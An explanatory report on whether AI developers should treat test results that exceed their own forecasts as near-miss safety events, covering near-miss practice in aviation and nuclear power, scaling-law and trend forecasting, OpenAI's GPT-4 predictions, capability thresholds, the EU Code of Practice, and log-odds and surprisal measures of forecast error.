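# Capability surprises in AI labs: should results that exceed internal forecasts be reported as near-misses?

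## Background: near-miss reporting, model training and capability tests

Suppose an AI company is testing a new model on 200 computer-security exercises. Its previous model solved 50 of them. The staff predict in writing that the new one will solve about 60, then run the test and find that it solves 124. They run it again and get about the same number. Every exercise took place on isolated machines, the company has not released the model, and nobody has been harmed.

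A result like this is a capability surprise, meaning a measured capability that is well outside the range in the developer's internal forecast or that nobody thought to forecast. Capability here means what a model can do on a stated kind of task when competent people prompt and equip it, and an internal forecast is a prediction that the developer records before it knows the result. Airlines, railways and nuclear plants keep records of near-misses, events that caused no harm but showed that harm was possible or that a safeguard was unreliable. Should AI developers record capability surprises in the same way, treating a good score as a safety event? The answer depends partly on what such records are for, and partly on how and when developers learn what their models can do.

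### Why safety-critical industries collect near-misses

Large accidents are rare in well-defended industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The psychologist James Reason's well-known explanation, in *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), is that these industries have several layers of protection, from automatic shutdowns to procedures and trained crews. Each layer has gaps, like the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese. Some open briefly when an operator makes a mistake. Others, which Reason called latent conditions, come from things that designers, builders and managers failed to anticipate, and can go unnoticed for years. An accident happens only when the holes in all the layers line up. Usually they do not, and the people in charge see no sign that a layer has weakened.

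Reason thought long stretches without an accident were dangerous because they make it easy to stop being afraid. Many layers of defence also make it harder for operators to see what is happening inside a system. He argued that where accidents are too rare to keep people wary, data on incidents and near-misses are the best substitute.

There is also a statistical reason to report near-misses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) pointed out in 2005 that as nuclear plants had fewer and milder incidents, the mandatory reports were becoming too few to support statistical conclusions. Smaller events are more numerous, and their trends can show which barriers fail most often. The IAEA's 2012 handbook, *Low Level Event and Near Miss Process for Nuclear Power Plants*, arranges events in a pyramid, with a few significant events at the top and a very large number of near-misses and minor weaknesses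 at the base.

The same handbook lists accidents that had visible precursors, which are conditions or events that tend to come before accidents of a given kind. Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a faulty relief valve misled the operators and the reactor lost coolant, plants of similar design had had trouble with such valves nine times. Before the 1999 train crash at Paddington in London, which killed 31 people, trains had passed the same signal at red eight times in about six years. These cases show that precursors existed, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could have used them to foresee the accidents, because the precursors were identified by looking back from the disaster. The Paddington signal was one of the 22 signals that trains had passed at red most often, so the railway had a short list of dangerous places but could not tell from the record which one would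 have a collision.

A near-miss causes no damage, so an organisation often learns of it only if somebody reports it. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, therefore made reporting one of five components of a safety culture. In an informed culture, the people who manage and operate a system have current knowledge of what makes it safe or unsafe. Reason regarded this as practically the same as a safety culture, and the other four components as what produces it. In a reporting culture, people are prepared to report their own errors and near-misses. That depends on a just culture, in which they trust that an honest report will not bring punishment but know that sabotage or recklessness will. Reason rejected a blanket amnesty as neither feasible nor desirable. A flexible culture lets control pass to the experts on the spot in an emergency and return to the usual hierarchy afterwards.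 A learning culture has the competence to draw the right conclusions from its information and the will to act on them. Much of that information comes from reports.

Experience in aviation suggests that a scheme's design affects how much people report. NASA collects confidential reports from American pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, waives penalties for most inadvertent violations they report within ten days. The scheme began with about 400 reports a month and was receiving more than 2,000 a month by the mid-1990s. Those counts measure willingness to report and do not by themselves show that flying became safer. British Airways offers somewhat better evidence on safety. The rate at which its crews filed safety reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while reports in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two thirds between the first half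 of 1993 and the first half of 1995. Without a comparison airline, though, we cannot tell how much of that fall came from the reporting.

British Airways also scanned its flight recorders for anything outside safe norms, which didn't depend on people reporting mistakes. Comparing test scores with written forecasts could work similarly. For schemes that rely on people to report, CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025) recommends anonymity, freedom from blame and short forms. It also suggests presenting near-misses to staff as healthy data, a chance to fix a problem before it causes a mishap.

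*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system of near-miss surveillance for AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers. Eight received 10 percent or less for risk culture, and eight scored equally low for speak-up culture. Microsoft received 75 percent for speak-up culture because its channels for raising concerns offer anonymity and protection from retaliation. These scores grade written policies, which may differ from how staff behave. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors look past the written policy and check whether a developer actively searches for hidden flaws before they cause incidents.

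### Two definitions of a near-miss

Industries broadly agree that near-misses are worth recording, but they define them differently. In the narrow sense, a near-miss is an event where harm was close and something stopped it. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *What is a close call?* defines a close call as "an accident that could have happened but did not". In the wide sense, a near-miss is any case where a safeguard or an assumption failed without harm. At a 2003 workshop, the Federal Railroad Administration, part of the same department, defined a close call as "an opportunity to improve safety practices" arising from a situation or incident with "a potential for more serious consequences". This definition does not require that an accident was about to happen.

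Even people who prefer the narrow sense disagree about whether harm must have been avoided mainly by luck. *Occurrence Reporting Criteria* (2017), the US Department of Energy's (DOE's) rules for its own sites, defined a near miss to an injury as an unexpected physical event in which no barrier prevented the injury, so that luck was the main reason nobody needed treatment. The standards body ASTM (2023), writing for the maritime industry, accepts a "fortuitous or intentional break" in the chain of events. If a pressure valve opens as designed and averts an explosion, ASTM's definition can include the event, but DOE's excludes it.

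The nuclear industry has a separate name for much of what the wide sense of "near miss" adds. The IAEA handbook defines a low level event as the "discovery of a weakness or a deficiency" which might have done damage if some other barrier had not held. Finding a corroded pipe on a routine inspection is a low level event, even though no accident was under way. The IAEA reserves "near miss" for the narrow sense but uses one reporting process for both kinds of event. DOE also kept them apart, and ranked the near miss lower. It classed a near miss to an injury as "informational", and the discovery that a site's approved safety analysis was inadequate one level higher. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise requires reports of many precursors to large-scale harm that never came close to causing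 it, including the manual or automatic activation of certain plant systems.

A narrow definition of a near-miss yields few reports, each about an event that nearly caused harm, but it leaves out weaknesses that nothing has yet exposed. A wide definition gives earlier warning but produces many more reports, most of which will matter little. Handling that volume is hard even for an experienced industry. Between 2006 and 2010, 70 percent of the IAEA's operational safety reviews of nuclear plants found weaknesses in how the plants reported and analysed low level events and near misses. AI policy is already divided in the same way. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that did. Neither definition has prevailed, and whether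 a capability surprise meets either one depends partly on whether a forecast counts as a safeguard.

### How developers make and test a model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In pretraining, which comes first, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network in small pieces, or tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. The average error is the pretraining loss. If p_i is the probability that the network gave to the i-th correct token, then over N tokens

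L = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i

and lower is better. A network that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. It would be as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words, and that number four is its perplexity, which is why researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Developers watch the loss throughout and can often predict its course from smaller runs, but it does not show them what the model can do. The loss is an average over all the text, so a drop from 1.39 to 1.35 could come with a large change in the ability to find security flaws in software, or with none. To measure specific abilities, developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals and test them while the run continues. These tests are rough. A model fresh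 from pretraining continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so testers first show it a few worked examples or briefly train the checkpoint further.

After pretraining comes post-training, in which developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Post-training can change a model's practical ability a great deal, and the pretraining loss does not directly measure that change.

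A capability test is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems, or longer assignments in which the model operates a computer inside a closed environment. The score depends on both the model and how testers set it up. They can write better prompts, supply a web browser or a tool for running code, fine-tune the model on similar tasks, or remove its trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. This effort to bring out the model's best performance is called elicitation, and two teams that put in different amounts of it can report quite different scores for the same model. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. A high score is stronger evidence of ability, although it can also mean that the answers leaked into the training text.

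Inference compute, the computation a model spends when someone uses it, matters as well. The same model can give a short answer, reason over many pages before answering, or make fifty separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 40 percent in ten attempts and 92 percent in fifty. The gain in practice is usually smaller, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes and someone or something must also recognise the attempt that worked. Recognition is easy in a hacking exercise, where it is clear whether the attack got in. A forecast that leaves out the number of attempts and the length of reasoning is therefore hard to check against a particular result.

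Several developers have published capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say a model needs stronger safeguards. A typical threshold concerns whether a model could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, or attack well-defended networks without human guidance. The safeguards include tighter security around the model's parameters, filters on its answers, and limits on who may use it. Some of these take months to put in place, so a developer has to start before tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, and must guess how much ability will increase between tests. If the company with the 200 exercises had set its threshold at 100, it would have believed from its forecast of 60 that it had time to prepare, when the model that scored 124 had already passed the threshold.

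A developer learns what its model can do in stages. During pretraining it sees the loss from hour to hour and gets rough scores whenever it tests a checkpoint, and these scores are its first chance to find an unexpected ability. Only the checkpoints from post-training give scores close to the performance users will see. The most demanding tests, with thorough elicitation and sometimes outside evaluators, tend to come late, often shortly before release, when the developer's own staff may have been using the model for some time. After release, users discover prompts and combinations of tools that the testers had not tried. A new tool or a larger reasoning budget can also improve an old model's performance without further training, and the developer may not learn of the change unless somebody runs the tests again.

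## How labs forecast what a model will be able to do

The staff in the opening example wrote down 60 out of 200 before they ran the test. They could have based that number on the results of smaller models, the trend of past scores, tests on a partly trained model, or their own sense of how the work was going. Developers can combine these methods. Researchers can fit a curve to the results of small training runs and make a forecast months ahead, but the curve predicts pretraining loss better than it predicts specific abilities. Testing a partly trained model measures the ability itself but leaves much less time to act on the result.

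### Fitting a scaling law to small runs

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources that went into training it, usually compute, the total number of arithmetic operations. The developer trains a series of small models in the way it intends to train the large one, fits a curve to their results, and reads off the curve's value at the large model's compute. For pretraining loss a common form is

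L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the compute and L the final loss. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, a floor that exists because no model can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. To take invented numbers, set the large run's compute to 1 and suppose that the small runs give a = 0.4, b = −0.1 and c = 0.8. A model with 1/10,000 of the compute then has a loss of about 1.80, one with 1/1,000 has about 1.60, and the large model should reach 1.20.

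The forecast assumes that the large run will behave as the small ones did, with the same kind of training text, the same design and no fault that appears only at scale. It is also sensitive to c, the floor. Small models are far above the floor, so a high floor with a steep slope and a low floor with a gentle slope may fit them about equally well but give different forecasts for the large model.

Predicting what the model can do is harder than predicting its loss. A multiple-choice score, for example, depends on whether the model prefers the right option to the particular wrong ones offered, which the average loss over ordinary text doesn't measure. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes tasks on which accuracy rises steadily with scale, levels off or falls, and concludes that no simple family of curves can cover them all. It proposes instead training a neural network on the records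 of many open models to predict a new model's later accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percent, against 3.56 percent for the usual S-shaped curve. However, a low average can hide a large error on the tasks a developer is most worried about, such as hacking.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Apple researchers fitted benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget, without first predicting the loss. Across 130 experiments and twelve popular benchmarks, the logarithm of accuracy followed a power law when the number of training tokens per parameter was fixed. They also extended the law to other ratios. Their largest models had 17 billion parameters and were trained on 350 billion tokens, so a developer with a much larger model would still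 have to extrapolate.

Researchers can test how far it is safe to extrapolate by leaving out the model trained with the most compute, fitting a curve to the others, and comparing the prediction with that model's actual performance. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) did this for models' pass rates on a set of problems. With one or a hundred attempts per problem, the forecasts were useful if the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's training compute, and the relative error then settled near 10 percent. With 10,000 attempts, the fit needed a model with about a thirtieth of the target's training compute, and the error settled at a higher level. The result covers one set of models on one benchmark, but it suggests that forecasts for heavy use of inference compute can't be extrapolated as far as forecasts for a single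 attempt.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used these forecasting methods on its own leading model. The training run was too large for much trial and error, so OpenAI built training methods meant to behave the same way at every scale and used predictions to check whether they did.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss and C is the training compute, to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started and used no partial results from the run. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

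It then tried to predict an ability. HumanEval is a set of 164 short problems that ask a model to write a function in the programming language Python, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that, approximately,

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where E is the average over the problems, and α and k are positive constants. The left side falls towards zero as the model improves and would be exactly zero for a model that never failed. With invented values of α = 0.5 and k = 0.2, a model with 1/1,000 of the full compute scores about 2.0 on the left side, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 14 percent (a geometric mean, since the formula averages logarithms). The full model scores 0.5, or 61 percent. OpenAI fitted the real constants to models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, and registered its predictions before training finished,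 using only information it had before training began.

This method can't cover problems that a model never solves, because a pass rate of zero has no finite logarithm, and very low pass rates take an enormous number of attempts to estimate. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the series solved at least once in a large number of tries. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest bucket, which OpenAI chose to plot. The other five forecasts were almost as accurate, with the main exception being the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

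That was a good result over a thousandfold gap in compute, ten times the gap that was safe to forecast across in the later backtest. OpenAI's work on making training predictable and the choice of problems may each explain some of the difference. But the method could only forecast performance on problems that much smaller models already solved occasionally. If none of the small models can do something at all, there are no data points to fit a curve to, and those are the abilities a safety team would most like to know about in advance.

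Extrapolating from smaller models can also get the direction of change wrong. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest that collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, asks the model whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy fell as OpenAI's earlier models grew, so extrapolation would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 did well. OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. It published forecasts only for loss and short programming problems, and none for the bar exam, on which GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 scored in the top tenth.

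OpenAI ended its account by saying that it planned to register performance predictions "across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped that others in the field would do the same. This went further than its practice for GPT-4, when it registered the forecasts during the training run and published them only with the results, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI about the dates.

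It is unclear whether any developer has kept to the pledge since. Outsiders cannot check predictions that a company registers privately. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the series of pretraining losses OpenAI published in November 2026 were measurements of models it had already trained, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had not been obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

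### Extending a trend

A forecaster can also ignore how models are trained, plot the best score at each date and continue the line. Outsiders can do this as well as developers, because it needs only published scores. The method assumes that whatever has driven progress so far will keep doing so at the same rate.

One much-used trend is the time horizon charted by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures tasks by how long they take a person, and asks how long a task a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50 or 80 percent. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it is

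H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon today. Small disagreements about d matter a great deal. From a horizon of two hours, a doubling time of four months gives 16 hours after a year, and a doubling time of seven months gives between six and seven.

Forecasts that extend a trend line go wrong when the rate of progress changes. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of capability. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Since then, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way. Extending the slower trend for two years would have given a forecast gain of 12 points, while the faster trend gives 28.

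Careful forecasters try to reduce this risk by comparing several curves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted a straight line, a hyperbola and other curves to the history of four measures, and judged each curve by how well it predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributes to reasoning models. Testing against held-back data is a sound way to choose among curves, but those data also come from the past, so they can't reflect methods that nobody has invented yet.

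A trend line can also predict benchmark results correctly while giving people the wrong idea of how AI performs on the work the benchmark represents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared extrapolations of METR's time horizon with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He argued that the extrapolations greatly overestimate the length of task that AI can handle in real research. He found that the horizon at 80 percent success in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

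The size of that gap is uncertain, because four months is a short period and OpenAI's researchers have been giving their agents harder and longer tasks as the agents improve, which can hold down the measured success rate even when ability is growing. Naam is still right that benchmarks favour tasks a program can mark right or wrong, and that a good deal of real work isn't like that. He credits METR with knowing about the problem and working on it. Forecasters should therefore make clear whether a trend describes benchmark tasks or real work.

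### Testing checkpoints

Testing checkpoints during training shortens the extrapolation, because the developer has already measured the model's ability partway through and only has to guess how much the rest of the training will add.

That guess can still be badly wrong. Suppose the previous model in the opening example solved 20 of the 200 exercises after pretraining and 50 after post-training, and the new model solves 30 after pretraining. If post-training adds 30 exercises again, the forecast is 60. If it multiplies the score by 2.5 again, the forecast is 75. The earlier model's scores fit both assumptions, and neither forecast accounts for a new post-training method that works much better than the old one.

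This was a smaller problem when OpenAI tested GPT-4. The pretrained and post-trained versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions. Since then, post-training has become a major source of progress. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributed nearly all the progress of that period to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research showing that post-training can change a model's scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute, so models with similar pretraining compute differ widely in what they can do.

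Elicitation is also a problem, because a developer that changes its test set-up between checkpoints cannot tell how much of a rise in the score comes from the testers' extra effort.

### Asking the staff

The remaining method is to ask people who know the model. Staff can predict capabilities that have no trend curve to extrapolate, and they know about planned changes before those changes show up in any data. A researcher who has watched a new training method succeed in small experiments has good reason to expect a break in the trend.

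Forecasters tend to anchor on the last model, and may also hope for a certain answer, for instance because a launch depends on it. They remember their predictions as better than they were unless somebody wrote them down. It helps if each person records a range alone before any discussion. For example, three people might expect the new model to solve 55, 60 and 90 exercises. If they agreed on a single number, such as the average of about 68, they would lose what may be the more useful fact, that one of them expects 90, perhaps because she works on post-training and the other two don't.

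### Forecasts and targets

A forecast is a prediction of what will happen, while a target is a result an organisation intends to bring about. Developers publish both, and the two are easy to confuse because a company that announces a goal with a date usually also says it expects to meet it.

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced the goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The Information described this at the time as Pachocki's "very specific prediction", and later reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he believed the company would have such a system by that date. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI called the intern a goal and said that, by its own measurements, it had reached that goal. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

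Meeting a target is weak evidence that a company can forecast. OpenAI could move people and computing power towards the goal if it fell behind, and it also decided what would count as meeting it. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't list the tasks or set a success rate. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the agents' unaided success rate at 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 23 and 13 percent in March. By type of work, the rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing inference and serving code.

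These figures don't contradict OpenAI's claim, because an intern who works under direction need not succeed unaided, but they don't confirm it either. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI met its goal. If OpenAI had forecast in March that unaided success on the longer tasks would be between 20 and 30 percent by October, the result would clearly have exceeded its forecast.

The difference affects any attempt to record capability surprises. A company that compares its results with modest targets will log fully expected results as surprises. If the targets are ambitious, a model could exceed everything the staff thought likely and still fall short, so nobody would log a surprise.

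### Forecasts in safety frameworks and the EU Code

A developer needs forecasts to decide when to start building safeguards. A single best-guess date is not enough, because the developer also needs to know how likely it is to have the model earlier. Suppose that the safeguards take six months to build, and that the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance of having a model above a capability threshold by January and a 50 percent chance by September. If it starts in March, it accepts a 50 percent risk of having the model before the safeguards are ready. To keep that risk to 10 percent, it must start the previous July.

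OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes three categories of capability that the company tracks so that it can prepare for them in advance: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. The Critical threshold therefore demands more foresight, because OpenAI has to be ready before it has a finished model to test.

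Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, preliminary tests of OpenAI's Astra model were strong enough that the company could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI treats a model as Critical if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. OpenAI had begun to tighten security during Astra's development. Without waiting for a final determination, it paused any work on the model that did not meet the stricter requirements.

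The pause disrupted research. In the following week, by OpenAI's figures, the chips allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the allotment to other models rose by 17.2 percent, making up for most of the decline. An earlier forecast might have let the company move the work to secure systems before it had to stop. But without knowing what level OpenAI had expected Astra to reach, an outsider cannot tell whether the test results surprised the company or were a possibility it had planned for. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI said later that month it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates to 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it.

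The European Union explicitly asks for forecasts in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow voluntarily to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code applies to the makers of the most advanced models. Signatories define tiers for the systemic risks they assess, and for each risk their framework must estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model in a higher tier than any of their current models has reached. They must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and on forecasts pooled by several companies.

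Because of the word "may", a signatory could apparently offer one date without any probabilities. The estimate also concerns when a company will cross into a new tier, not how well its next model will do on a test. A model could therefore do far better than its developer expected and remain in the same tier, and the estimate would still look correct. A signatory can also confirm its framework as late as two weeks before it puts the model on the market, when it may well know what that model can do. Later changes should be easier to follow, since signatories have to keep a changelog that explains how and why they updated the framework.

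According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the companies that signed the Code have discussed with the Commission how to combine their estimates into an industry-wide view. Pooling could reduce individual errors and would let companies contribute without revealing their plans. But readers could not tell from the pooled figure which company had been wrong, so it would not replace each company's own forecast.

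The Code also requires signatories to run quick evaluations throughout a model's life at trigger points they choose, which can be based on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or the tools the model can use. They must also carry out a fuller assessment before the model goes on the market. Choosing trigger points involves a forecast, even if nobody writes it down. For example, a developer that tests after every doubling of compute is assuming that a model will not go from safely below a threshold to well above it within one doubling.

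### What a forecast has to state

A forecast can be tested only if it specifies, before anyone sees the result, the test, the expected score and how large an error counts as a miss. "The new model will be much better at hacking" specifies none of these, so it could hardly turn out to be wrong. "It will solve about 60 of the 200 exercises" gives a test and a score but no margin of error, so if the model solves 75, people can disagree about whether the forecast missed.

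A forecast needs a quantity to predict, which means a named test, a particular version of it and a rule for scoring. The scale used to measure the forecast's error also matters. If a developer predicts 90 percent and the model scores 95, the forecast was off by only five points, but the model made half as many mistakes as predicted. For a safeguard that depends on the model failing, the number of mistakes may matter more than the score.

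A forecast also needs to specify a date and a model. If a training run is delayed, "our systems will reach this score by June" could turn out wrong while "the model now in training will reach this score" turns out right. A forecaster who uses a scaling law should also record the planned compute. If the developer then doubles the compute, the score may exceed the forecast even though the scaling law was accurate.

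A forecast also needs a distribution, or at least a prediction interval, which is a range that should contain the result with a stated probability. The staff might have written that the model had a 90 percent chance of solving between 45 and 85 exercises. A score of 75 would then fall within the range, and 124 would fall well outside it. A company could dishonestly make its ranges so wide that results never fall outside them, for example by always writing "between 0 and 200." Detecting this takes a series of forecasts, because about one result in ten should fall outside an honest 90 percent range.

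Finally, the forecast has to state the elicitation it assumes (prompts, tools and any fine-tuning for the test) and the inference budget (length of reasoning and number of attempts). These assumptions can matter more than everything else in the forecast. Suppose that the new model always solves 53 of the 200 exercises, has a 5 percent chance per attempt on each of another 140, and can never solve the last seven. With one attempt at each exercise, it should solve 53 + 7 = 60, as the staff predicted. With ten independent attempts, its chance on each of the 140 rises to about 40 percent, and it should solve about 109 in total. If the staff assumed one attempt and the testers allowed ten, most of the gap between 60 and 124 could come from the change in the test, even if nobody had misjudged the model.

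## When a result counts as a surprise

Whether a result is a capability surprise depends only on how far it fell from the forecast, which anyone can check once the forecast states its test, range and assumptions. People also call results "surprising" because they are dangerous, exciting or a large gain over the last model, but a developer that does the same will end up with a list of its most newsworthy results instead of its failed predictions.

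A developer may make several forecasts for the same test, and whether the result counts as a surprise can depend on which one it is compared with. Suppose the staff forecast a score of 30 percent before training begins and raise this to 36, 43 and then 50 percent as they test checkpoints. The finished model scores 55. The last forecast was nearly right, but the developer had used the first to decide when to start building safeguards. It should therefore keep every forecast with its date, and compare the result with the one it used for planning.

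### Large gains, crossed thresholds and impressive results

The cases below use the same 200 computer-security exercises, with a capability threshold of 100. Each gives the staff's 90 percent prediction interval and then the score.

| | Score below the threshold | Score above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the interval** | The last model solved 50. Interval 70 to 95, score 88. The gain is large, and the staff predicted it. | The last model solved 96. Interval 95 to 110, score 104. A small, predicted gain crosses the threshold. |
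| **Outside the interval** | A small, cheap model. Interval 20 to 35, score 48. This is a surprise, though the last full-size model solved 50. | The last model solved 50. Interval 45 to 85, score 124. This is a surprise, a large gain and a crossing at once. |

GPT-4's pass rate on short Python problems belongs in the top left cell because it was a large gain that OpenAI had mostly predicted. Outside evaluators also see gains they expected. METR estimated the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and called it an "on-trend improvement" over GPT-5.

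A threshold marks a level of ability, regardless of what anyone expected. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheaper Terra and Luna, as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and none as High in AI self-improvement. The models' classifications would be the same whether OpenAI had expected them for a year or learned of them the week before.

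Whether a result impresses people depends on what they already knew. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced an experimental model that had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medal was weak evidence of any new ability. By the difficulty ratings of the US team's coach, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, because the models had one submission each and left no logical gaps in the five proofs.

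The medal was very surprising by the forecasts of a 2022 tournament that asked when an AI would win IMO gold. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had given the eventual outcome a probability of 2.3 percent, and experts in the field 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But by the spring of 2025, models had done well enough on a similar American contest that the medal did not surprise Epoch AI's writer at all.

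The evidence from inside OpenAI is thinner. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quoted the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who wrote that the result surprised even many of the company's own researchers, but the quote includes no forecast. Brown's colleague Alexander Wei described a forecast of his own in a post reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. He recalled predicting in 2021 that AI would score 30 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, by July 2025, and thinking everyone else was too optimistic. But that forecast was four years old and concerned an easier test. We would need a forecast from the months before the contest to say how far the medal result was from what OpenAI expected.

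### Measuring the distance

A forecast is best thought of as a probability distribution over the possible scores. The simplest measure of surprise is the result's percentile in that distribution. A score at the 99th percentile has only 1 percent of the probability above it. Staff who record only a 90 percent interval have usually specified just the 5th and 95th percentiles, so they need to assume a shape for the distribution to find the percentile of a score outside that interval.

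With a shape in hand, they can calculate a standardised error, the number of standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) between the forecast and the result. Percentages are awkward for this, since a rise from 90 to 95 percent is a much bigger step than one from 50 to 55. Statisticians therefore convert a success rate p into log-odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale the rise from 90 to 95 percent is 0.75 and the rise from 50 to 55 is only 0.20. If a normal curve, the familiar bell shape, describes the forecast in log-odds, the upper bound of a 90 percent interval lies 1.645 standard deviations above the centre. For a result above the forecast, the standard deviation s and the standardised error z are then

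s = (logit(upper bound) − logit(forecast)) / 1.645

z = (logit(result) − logit(forecast)) / s

Suppose a developer forecasts that its next model will succeed on 30 percent of a suite of cyber tasks, with a 90 percent interval from 20 to 42 percent, and the model succeeds on 55 percent. In log-odds, the forecast is −0.85, the upper bound is −0.32 and the result is 0.20. The upper bound is 0.52 above the forecast, so s is about 0.32. The result is 1.05 above the forecast, so z is about 3.3. On a normal curve, a result at least this high has a chance of about 1 in 2,000, which puts it at about the 99.95th percentile. The lower bound gives almost the same value of s, because the interval is lopsided in percentages but nearly symmetrical in log-odds.

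Other forecasts concern an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a gold medal, and there is no error to standardise. For these the natural measure is surprisal, which depends only on the probability P that the forecaster gave to what happened:

surprisal = −log₂ P

Surprisal is measured in bits. A coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a 1-in-2,000 event has about 11. Applying the formula to the 2022 tournament shows which outcomes were furthest from the forecasts. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and QuALITY asks questions about long texts.

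| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
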